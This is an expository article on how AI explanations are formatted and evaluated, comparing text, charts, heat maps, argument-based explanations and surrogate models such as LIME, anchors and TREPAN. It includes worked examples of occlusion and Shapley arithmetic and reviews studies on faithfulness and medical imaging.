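# Explanation formats for AI systems: text, visual, argument-based and surrogate-model explanations and whom they serve

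## What an explanation format is and who reads explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. One of its earliest examples is Mycin, a medical expert system of the 1970s. Specialists had written Mycin's knowledge by hand as IF-THEN rules, so when a doctor asked in English why it had reached a conclusion, the program could print the rules it had applied. A modern neural network instead learns millions or billions of numerical settings from data, and printing them would not explain its conclusions to anyone. Researchers have therefore built hundreds of methods to explain such models, using sentences, bar charts, heat maps, reasons for and against, or small models that imitate the large one.

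*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of how a model reasons, functions or behaves. This definition covers both what is presented and how it is presented, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two.

### Content and format

Explanation content is the information an explanation carries, often a set of feature attributions. A feature is one input to a model, such as a patient's age, a word or a region of an image, and a feature attribution is a score for that feature's influence on one prediction. Explanation format is the form in which the content reaches the reader.

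An experiment on QCancer, an algorithm that predicts cancer risk, shows that an explanation's content and format can vary separately. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictitious 65-year-old woman for whom QCancer gives a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. A method called Occlusion-1 scores each of her features by resetting that feature alone to a healthy baseline and recording the change in the prediction. Her difficulty in swallowing scores about 31 percentage points. One version of the explanation shows this score as a red bar, and another gives the same content as a line of text stating how much the symptom raised her risk. The experiment also used a bar chart from SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. This chart has the same format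 as the Occlusion-1 chart but different content.

The SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text differ in both explanation method and format, so if readers do better with the text, nobody can tell which difference helped them. Rago and colleagues could point to only a limited number of earlier studies that had considered the effect of format.

Habit is part of the reason. SHAP results usually appear as bar charts, and those of Grad-CAM (a method for image classifiers) as heat maps, so people come to use the method's name for the picture. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note that other surveys also analyse an explanation together with the method that generated it. Their own review of 82 user studies separates four things: how a method generates the explanation, its content, its format, and whether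 the reader can interact with it. A method's results can be shown in formats other than the usual one. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that the same SHAP values can become a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary.

The separation is not complete, however. An Occlusion-1 score is easy to put into words (the risk would fall this far without the symptom), whereas a SHAP score is an average that is hard to express in a sentence, and Rago and colleagues wrote text only for Occlusion-1. Display choices also reduce content, as their explanations showed only six of QCancer's fifteen features. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) builds a general framework around this selection step. An analyst draws evidence from a model, selects some of it and gives an account, which the recipient then interprets using different assumptions. Zhong adds that fitting a method into the framework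 does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

### How researchers classify formats

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, made format a category in its own right. They sorted more than 200 papers on XAI methods into five groups:

- Numeric explanations give scores, vectors or tables of numbers.
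- Rules are IF-THEN statements, for example that a person of a certain age in a certain country earns over a certain sum.
- Textual explanations are natural-language statements, such as a sentence naming the bird in a photograph and the markings that identify it.
- Visual explanations include heat maps, graphs and scatter plots.
- Mixed explanations combine these, as when a heat map comes with a caption.

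In the study of argumentation, an argument has premises, an inference rule and a conclusion, and it can attack another argument that conflicts with it. An argument-based explanation uses support and attack to connect reasons, often feature values, to a prediction and to each other. Premises and a conclusion look much like IF and THEN, and Vilone and Longo accordingly file argument-based methods under rules, except for one that extracts arguments from a network of probabilities, which they file under mixed. But an ordinary list of rules has no attacks, whereas a new argument can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion. That difference seems reason enough to treat arguments as a separate format.

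A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, for one case or for all cases. Surrogates appear in several categories of the classification. Distill-and-Compare, which trains a transparent "student" on the outputs of a complex "teacher", is listed under numeric explanations because the student yields a contribution for each feature. TREPAN, which queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs, is under rules, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, is under mixed explanations. Vilone and Longo also describe a method that pairs a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with one readable tree and, where the two agree, puts the readable tree's decision steps into a sentence. "Surrogate" therefore describes how an explanation is produced, and the reader may get a chart, a rule or a sentence, or may work through the small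 model itself.

The numeric category is also unclear, since Vilone and Longo illustrate it with scores that users see as bar plots and surface charts. Later taxonomies do not agree on a set of formats. Nauta and colleagues list 14 types of explanation, with separate entries for importance scores and heat maps, although a heat map may just display such scores. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recognise three formats (textual, visual and hybrid) and treat rules as content rather than format, along with feature importance, examples, data summaries, and counterfactuals, which present changed inputs that would have led to a different output. Dhar and colleagues have numerical, visual, textual and interactive formats, and count rules as text. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) puts examples and counterfactuals in the same list as text and pictures. *Human-Centered Explainability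 in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports two more lists, one of them "visual, verbal, and analytic", and also mentions spoken output.

An IF-THEN rule therefore counts as a format in one classification scheme, as content in another and as a type of text in a third. Readers can interpret a claim that "rules beat charts" only if they know what the study participants saw.

### Scope, timing and truthfulness

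A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as this patient's risk. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole.

Some models are designed to be readable. A short decision tree or a scoring sheet serves as its own explanation, though a tree with thousands of branches is too large for anyone to follow. For other models, researchers use a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation. Post hoc methods apply to almost any model, but Sokol and Flach (2021) warn in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that the resulting explanations can misrepresent the model.

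Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Fidelity is a narrower term for how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, since two models can give the same answers through different computations.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over an image or text that marks the parts scored as most influential. Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise horses partly by their riders, the kind of fault that Vilone and Longo describe researchers looking for. A saliency map that highlighted the rider would seem wrong to a viewer even though it was faithful. Unfaithful maps can also be convincing. Nauta and colleagues recount work by Adebayo and others, who found that some saliency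 maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well take it for the reason the model answered "bird".

Explanations in words raise the same worry. A natural-language explanation is a sentence or passage that gives reasons for a prediction. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Both can read fluently, but that is not evidence that they are faithful.

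Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output on new cases. Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, which a plausible explanation may encourage.

### Who reads explanations

Whether an explanation produces understanding depends on what the reader already knows. Sokol and Flach use the example of a light switch. Someone who knows that flipping it lights the bulb can operate it, which is all most people usually need. If they also understand the circuit, they can reason about other circuits.

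Developers need to find out why a model fails and fix it, so they want detailed, faithful explanations and can accept a slow method. Auditors, including compliance officers and regulators, have to judge whether the model is fair, robust and lawful across many cases, so an explanation of a single case is of limited use to them.

A domain expert such as a doctor has to make a decision about a single case, often quickly. Doctors can check an explanation against medical knowledge, which matters most when the model is wrong. Dhar and colleagues group doctors and bankers together as "operators". Many people who use AI tools have no such expertise, for instance someone reading a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject. They have to decide when to accept the output and when to look elsewhere. The people affected by a decision, such as patients and loan applicants, may never use the system themselves.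 They need to understand the outcome, contest it, or learn what they could change.

These are roles more than kinds of people, since a developer who audits a model is acting as an auditor. People in different roles can also want an explanation for the same purpose. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) list the purposes of explanation as justifying a decision, controlling a system, improving it and discovering something new.

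An explanation designed for one reader can easily leave out another. Dhar and colleagues describe an imagined hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. A designer who picks the obvious reader, the clinician, and the obvious format, a ranked bar chart, has overlooked the patient. Research often overlooks patients too. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 75 involved people with formal medical training, and only three examined how people who had experienced a particular condition dealt with explanations.

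Several authors propose which formats suit which readers. Vilone and Longo suggest rules for developers and a "story" for the lay public, citing a paper from 1989. Dhar and colleagues propose numbers for developers and text for the people affected. These are reasonable guesses that still need testing.

### A small example

Imagine a model that predicts the risk of a disease from two symptoms.

| Symptoms present | Predicted risk |
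|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 4% |
| A and B | 20% |

For a patient with both symptoms, the four formats might look like this:

- Text: "The predicted risk is 20% because the patient has symptoms A and B."
- Chart: two bars pointing towards higher risk, the one for A slightly longer than the one for B.
- Argument: "A supports high risk; B supports high risk; nothing attacks that conclusion."
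- Simpler model, here as a rule: "If A and B are both present, the risk is high; otherwise it is low."

The four versions differ in content. Either symptom alone leaves the risk at 5% or below, and only the rule makes clear that both are needed to raise it. But the rule omits the 20% figure. Only the chart ranks the symptoms, and a reader of the sentence cannot tell whether one symptom would have been enough. A researcher who showed these versions to four groups of patients would be testing content at least as much as format.

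### What each kind of evidence can establish

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an XAI method between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported the method only with hand-picked examples. Only 22% reported a study with users, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved domain experts.

Mathematical analysis and tests on models can help researchers assess faithfulness and fidelity. A researcher can scramble a model's learned settings and check that the explanation changes, or delete the feature that the explanation scores highest and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation that stays the same after the scrambling has clearly failed, but passing either test does not prove that an explanation is accurate. Tests without people also cannot show how a nurse, for example, would interpret the explanation.

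In a controlled experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to two explanations that differ only in format, then attribute any difference in what people do, such as spotting the model's errors, to the format. Such an experiment cannot establish whether the explanation was true to the model, because people can prefer an explanation that misdescribes it. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expected.

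Surveys and interviews record what readers want, what gets in their way at work and what they think they have understood. Readers can be wrong about what they have understood, so Rago and colleagues measured comprehension separately from participants' own ratings of it.

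## Charts and heat maps: how they are computed and tested

To make a bar chart or heat map, a program computes an attribution score for each feature, often keeps only the largest scores, rescales them to fit the display, and draws each as the length of a bar or the colour of a word or image region. Most problems come from the first step, because methods define a feature's influence differently.

### Two ways to score a feature

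Occlusion, the method behind the Occlusion-1 scores in the QCancer experiment, resets one feature at a time. For a case x and a model f, the score of feature i is

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value})$$

In the two-symptom example from the previous section, a patient with both symptoms has a predicted risk of 20%. Without A the risk would be 4%, so occlusion gives A a score of 16 points. Without B it would be 5%, so B scores 15. These scores sum to 31, but the two symptoms together raise the risk by only 19 points, from 1% to 20%. A alone adds 4 points, B alone adds 3, and the other 12 appear only when both are present. The sum is too high because occlusion counts those 12 points in full under each symptom.

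Shapley values, which SHAP uses, avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the change in the prediction. Start with the baseline patient, switch the features to the real patient's values one at a time, and note how much each switch moves the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order:

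$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all M features, S is a set of features that have already switched, and f(S) is the prediction with only those features at the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two symptoms there are only two orders. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 1% to 5%, which is 4 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 4% to 20%, which is 16 points. The average is 10. For B the figures are 3 and 15, which average 9. The scores sum to 19, the full change from the baseline. This is always true because every order starts at the baseline risk and ends at the real patient's risk.

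Shapley values add up to the total rise in risk, but they don't show how much of that rise depends on both symptoms being present. If another model always added 10 points for A and 9 for B, whether or not the other was present, its Shapley values for this patient would also be 10 and 9, and its chart would look identical. But removing A would leave a risk of 10% in that model and 4% in the original. The occlusion score captures this difference, so someone who suspects that symptom A is a recording error needs that score rather than the Shapley values, which are for dividing up the rise in risk.

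Shapley values are also slow to compute. Fifteen features have 32,768 on-off combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. Some combinations may describe very rare kinds of patient, because the features tend to occur together in real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, recommends that researchers acknowledge this weakness when applying such methods to tables with correlated features.

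### The arithmetic of the QCancer patient

The same surplus is much larger in Rago and colleagues' cancer example. QCancer gives the fictitious 65-year-old woman a risk of 31.9%. Subtracting a feature's occlusion score from that figure gives the prediction with only that feature set to its baseline value.

| Feature (baseline value) | Occlusion score, in points | Prediction with only this feature changed |
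|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing (none) | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 (40) | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion (none) | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking (non-smoker) | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite (none) | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 (25) | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The six scores sum to about 108 points, more than three times the risk they are supposed to explain. The other nine features score zero because the woman matches the baseline patient on them, so their missing bars do not account for the discrepancy.

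The chart shows that the prediction depends on several features at once and falls sharply if any one of the top few is removed. The bars can't be read as shares of the risk, because difficulty swallowing scores 30.8 and the next feature 28.7, which together far exceed the total of 31.9 points. For the same reason, adding two bars doesn't give the effect of changing both features. Rago and colleagues anticipated this mistake, and their comprehension test included a wrong answer that described a score as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature.

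The text version can cause a different error. It states that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", meaning percentage points. Someone who reads this as a relative increase would calculate the risk without the symptom as about 24%, when QCancer's estimate would be 1.1%. In both formats, the scores describe the model's prediction, not the patient's body, so the bar for indigestion does not mean that an antacid would make her less likely to have cancer.

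### How a network's calculation becomes a heat map

An image has far too many pixels for a bar chart, and a single pixel means little. Grad-CAM instead scores coarse regions, using numbers from inside the network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network (one that scans an image for learned patterns) that they had trained on chest X-rays. The steps were these:

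1. The network turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into 1,024 grids, or channels, of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell records how strongly some learned pattern appears in that part of the image.
2. For one finding, such as an enlarged heart, a program calculates how much the network's score would change if the value in a cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Its average over a channel becomes that channel's weight.
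3. The program multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the 1,024 grids.
4. It sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the 10 × 10 grid to the size of the X-ray, colours it and lays it over the image.

In symbols, the value of cell (u, v) is

$$L(u,v) = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Bigr)$$

where A<sub>k</sub> is channel k and α<sub>k</sub> is its weight. The smooth glow that a doctor sees therefore comes partly from enlarging a very coarse grid, and evidence against the finding has vanished from the picture.

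For this type of network, the map's cells before step 4 sum exactly to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude from this that the map only spreads the score over the image, so it is not independent evidence that the score is right.

The same kinds of calculation can be used to colour words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that colours text by estimated Shapley values. In its example, GPT-4o-mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. The tool deletes random pieces of the text, collects ten answers from the model for each shortened version, and records how often they contain "no". A weighted regression turns these frequencies into a score for each piece, which determines the piece's colour.

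The user has to choose how large the scored pieces of text are. In one example, scoring whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones. Splitting them into phrases showed that the model had responded to two facts, that tartare was the only dish and that the customer would not eat it raw. Boyle and colleagues checked both versions by deleting or inserting the highest-scoring pieces first and tracking how quickly the answer changed. On this check, the version using phrases scored 0.96 and the version using whole sentences scored 0.77.

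Two other methods take less computation because they don't query the model repeatedly. One colours each word by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that word's input. The other colours each word by its attention weight, which sets how much that word's internal representation counts when the model combines the representations of all the words. The model computes these weights anyway, so a program only has to colour the words.

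### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the scrambling test mentioned in the previous section in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including the image classifier Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input. After each replacement, they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals.

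Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not change even when the whole network was random. Their maps resemble the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel values. Because of that multiplication, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heat map after several stages of scrambling the model. But the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

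In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, although these networks did no better than guessing on new images.

The test has since become a standard check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes it among the results that researchers should report. However, its outcome depends on how one measures similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test with two measures but omits a popular third, citing a 2023 criticism by Binder and others that similarity can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives the scrambling. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an example from a medical image model. After full randomisation, one type of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but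 the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top-scoring patches, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the map depends on the model.

Passing this test also proves little. In the chest X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of both networks, and the Grad-CAM maps changed almost entirely, with average correlations of 0.030 and −0.125 between old and new maps. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still nearly useless for spotting mistakes, as described below.

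Deletion tests go further by checking whether the highlighted regions affect the output. But covering part of an X-ray with a grey square produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may drop for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists other choices that alter the results: the size of the deleted regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted answer or in the correct one.

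### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, heat maps can also be compared with an expert's outline of the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured overlap (the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover) and the hit rate, the proportion of maps whose brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

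Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but worse than the radiologists. Its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than theirs, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on small findings, complicated shapes and findings that appeared in several places. The maps could be poor even when the network predicted well. The network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and wires, but the map's brightest point fell on them only 35.7% of the time.

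In 2026 tests on the same collection of outlines, heat maps still fell short of radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), compared with 0.888 for radiologists. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks do not reliably produce better explanations.

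These numbers do not directly measure faithfulness, because a mismatch has two possible causes. The map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which. A match does not establish faithfulness either. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedicalPatchNet* that a map which neatly outlines fluid around the lung is a poor explanation if the network based its decision on something else. They cite a network that sometimes recognised pneumonia from the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side.

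Their own model, MedicalPatchNet, helps to separate the two causes. It cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch without seeing the others, and averages the scores. Its map displays those scores, with optional smoothing, so it is unlikely to misrepresent which patches counted. The model classified images about as well as an ordinary network, and its map's hit rate was 0.485, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on that network. So even a map taken directly from the model's calculation missed the radiologists' outline about half the time. Presumably, most of those misses occurred because the model used areas outside the outline, and a better explanation method would not remove them.

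A more practical question for hospitals is whether an odd-looking map can warn that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions per network at the training hospital and at sites in California and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. For each map, they measured how strongly the highlighting concentrated on the chest, then tested whether this separated correct findings from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the training hospital, DenseNet-121's maps scored 0.484, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. Adding the maps to a detector based on confidence improved its score by at most 0.011.

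False alarms usually had maps that looked as sensible as those for correct reports. In these cases, the network had found strong evidence of a disease inside the chest, but its report was wrong. The DenseNet maps did carry some information in Hanoi (0.618), but in the opposite direction from the training hospital, so a warning rule tuned at the training hospital made detection worse in Hanoi. The study used one summary of each map and no human readers. Showing what people do with such maps requires experiments with doctors, which a later section covers.

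### The dispute over attention

Attention maps can look like explanations because a model that gives a word a large weight seems to be relying on it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption on tasks that included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Most of their results are for a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions.

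Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients and with the ranking obtained by leaving out one word at a time. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 for film reviews, between 0.38 and 0.47 for discharge summaries, and about 0.1 for one set of newsgroup posts. They then searched for different attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave effectively the same output. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

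In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the attention weights inside trained text classifiers. They reached the milder conclusion that attention predicts which inputs matter, but noisily, and that gradients often rank them better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they argued that the earlier results did not rule out attention as an explanation and proposed four tests for deciding when it can serve as one. They also found alternative weights in one of these tests.

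The search for alternative weights seems the weaker half of the case against attention, because a model that could have reached its answer with other weights may still have relied on the actual ones. The low correlations with gradients are stronger evidence, although Jain and Wallace admit that gradients are an imperfect measure too. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on most classification tasks, which suggests that the low correlations come from the way a BiLSTM combines words. Its representation of "was" already contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on "was" also applies to that information.

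That argument concerned small networks with a single attention layer, whereas current language models have dozens. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, revisited the issue in vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. To map which patches of a chest X-ray mattered, they greyed out each one in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared this map with the model's attention.

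The correlation was slightly negative in three versions of the medical model MedGemma (−0.050 to −0.168) and in the general model Qwen3-VL (−0.117). Attention correlated positively in a fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect to explain. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were about +0.06. Correlations this small suggest that attention is largely unrelated to what matters, more than that it is inversely related. Integrated gradients did no better on the first set.

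None of the methods tried on these models placed more than 22% of its highlighting inside the radiologists' outlines. This is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because the figure for one of the ordinary classifiers that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for comparison was only about 21%. The patch-by-patch test is a better reason to distrust the maps.

### What a heat map leaves out

Even an entirely faithful heat map does not show which feature of a highlighted region the model responded to. If the map highlights the heart on an X-ray that the model labels "enlarged heart", the model may have responded to the heart's width, the brightness of that region or a pacemaker wire lying across it. All three would produce much the same highlighting. Even in MedicalPatchNet, where the contribution of each patch is explicit, the display does not show which pattern inside a patch produced its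 score. A heat map also omits how regions combine. If a diagnosis requires two signs together, both areas are highlighted, just as they would be if either sign were enough.

*Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis on vision models, distinguishes where a model looks from what it perceives there. Fel found that heat maps helped people identify biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. A heat map can show that a classifier relies on a rider to recognise a horse, but it is less helpful when a classifier confuses two diseases that affect the same part of the lung, because the highlighted location is the same for both.

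One of Fel's responses is CRAFT, a method that extracts recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from a network's internal activity and scores the importance of each. A companion method generates images of these concepts. The images bring the viewer closer to knowing what the network detected, but the viewer still has to work out what each one represents and why it should count towards the answer.

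## Surrogate models: how a simple model stands in for a complex one

A bar chart or heat map shows scores for the parts of one input, but readers can't use it to calculate what the model would do with another input. A surrogate model is a small model, so they can use it to estimate that output. For example, a doctor can use the surrogate to work out by hand how a patient's risk would change without one symptom, though the original model might give a different answer.

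### Local surrogates: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate. Their first illustration is a model that predicts flu. The LIME explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To produce such a list, a program needs only the model's outputs, not its internal settings:

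1. It describes the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as words, symptoms or patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, removing a random selection of parts from each. A removed word disappears, and a removed image patch turns grey.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original case.
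5. It selects a few parts and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs using only those. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the original model, G is the family of allowed surrogates, z is an altered copy of the original case x, and z′ is the list of parts that z still contains. The weight π<sub>x</sub>(z) is exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The sum measures how badly the surrogate g matches f near x. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the surrogate simple, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to rule out any surrogate with more than a fixed number of terms.

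To check LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained interpretable classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The result is encouraging, but a short list of words suits such models unusually well. They also describe a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro". No list of image patches can explain it, because the colour is in all of them. If a model's output is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

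### Rules that hold a prediction in place

The same three researchers proposed a different local surrogate, the anchor, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is an IF-THEN rule that is sufficient for a prediction, meaning that while its conditions hold, changes to the rest of the input rarely alter the output. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the two measures used to choose a rule. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction as the original case, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The program looks for the rule with the highest coverage that still reaches a required precision, which is 95% by default according to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022).

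In the two-symptom model, if all four combinations are equally common and a risk above 10% counts as high, only patients with both symptoms are high-risk. For a patient with both symptoms, the rule "A" covers half of the combinations, but only half of those are high-risk, so it fails. The rule "A and B" covers a quarter and is always right, so it is the anchor. For a patient with neither symptom, either "no A" or "no B" is enough to guarantee low risk. These two rules have identical precision and coverage, so the program has to pick one arbitrarily.

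A rule's precision also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If 96% of patients with A also had B, the rule "A" would meet the 95% requirement for the high-risk patient, even though the model had not changed. The text version of Anchors treats the words in a document as independent, so it may measure precision on combinations that rarely occur.

In practice, the program estimates precision from samples and tests only some of the possible rules. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the standard software favors the shortest rule because short rules tend to have wide coverage. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* gives a healthcare example from 2021. For a patient whose predicted outcome was death, the anchor was a single condition, "M Best = 1b", with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. "M Best" is presumably the cancer-staging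 code for spread. Most patients could not understand such a rule, though an oncologist could check it quickly.

### Surrogates for the whole model

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network on all inputs. The network labels a set of cases, and TREPAN chooses the question that best separates them by label. It then extends the branch where the tree and the network still disagree most, based on how many cases reach that branch and how often the tree's labels differ from the network's. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of training data as the branches multiply, but TREPAN can generate more cases and have the network label them. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

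Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model instead of on real outcomes. If the student is additive, its output is a sum of separate effects:

$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each h can be any curve, so an auditor can plot, for example, how the score rises and falls with age. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained one additive model to predict a risk model's scores and another to predict what actually happened to the people scored. Where the two curves for a feature differ, the risk model may be giving that feature more or less weight than the outcomes justify. The method suits outside auditors because it requires the scores but not access to the model.

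### What fidelity measures

In the two-symptom example, a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally gives a risk, in percentage points, of −2 + 10A + 9B, where A and B are each 1 if that symptom is present and 0 if not.

| Symptoms present | Original model | Linear surrogate | Rule: "A and B, therefore high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | −2% | Low |
| A only | 5% | 8% | Low |
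| B only | 4% | 7% | Low |
| A and B | 20% | 17% | High |

Fidelity, or how closely a surrogate matches its model, depends on how it is measured. The linear surrogate's predicted risks have an R² of about 0.83, which means that they reproduce about 83% of the variation in the model's four outputs. With a 10% decision threshold, the surrogate agrees with the model every time, even though it predicts a negative risk for a healthy patient. With a 6% threshold, it would wrongly flag the patients who have only one symptom, and agreement would fall to half. The rule also matches every decision at the 10% threshold, but it has no R² because it gives no probability. A claim of "100% fidelity" therefore means little without the output compared, the threshold and the set of cases.

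A surrogate can also match all of the model's decisions and still misdescribe how the model works. According to the linear surrogate, removing A from a patient with both symptoms lowers the risk by 10 points, but in the model the risk falls by 16. Adding a term for A and B together fixes this, since 1 + 4A + 3B + 12AB reproduces all four risks exactly. But a model with fifteen features has 105 possible pairs, plus any effects that need three features at once. A surrogate that included them all would be no easier to read than the original model.

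### Different runs and different methods

LIME's explanation depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose LIME fits its simple model to all four combinations of symptoms for the patient who has both. Her case has a weight of 1, each copy missing one symptom has a weight of w, and the copy missing both has a weight of w².

| Weight w | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
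| 0.5 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
| Close to 0 | 16 | 15 |

In this example, the top row equals the Shapley values in the previous section, and the bottom row equals the occlusion scores. All the numbers are correctly calculated from the same model. They differ because a wide neighbourhood averages over patients with and without the other symptom, while a very narrow one considers only removing a single symptom from this patient. A reader who sees only "A: 12" cannot know which comparison produced it.

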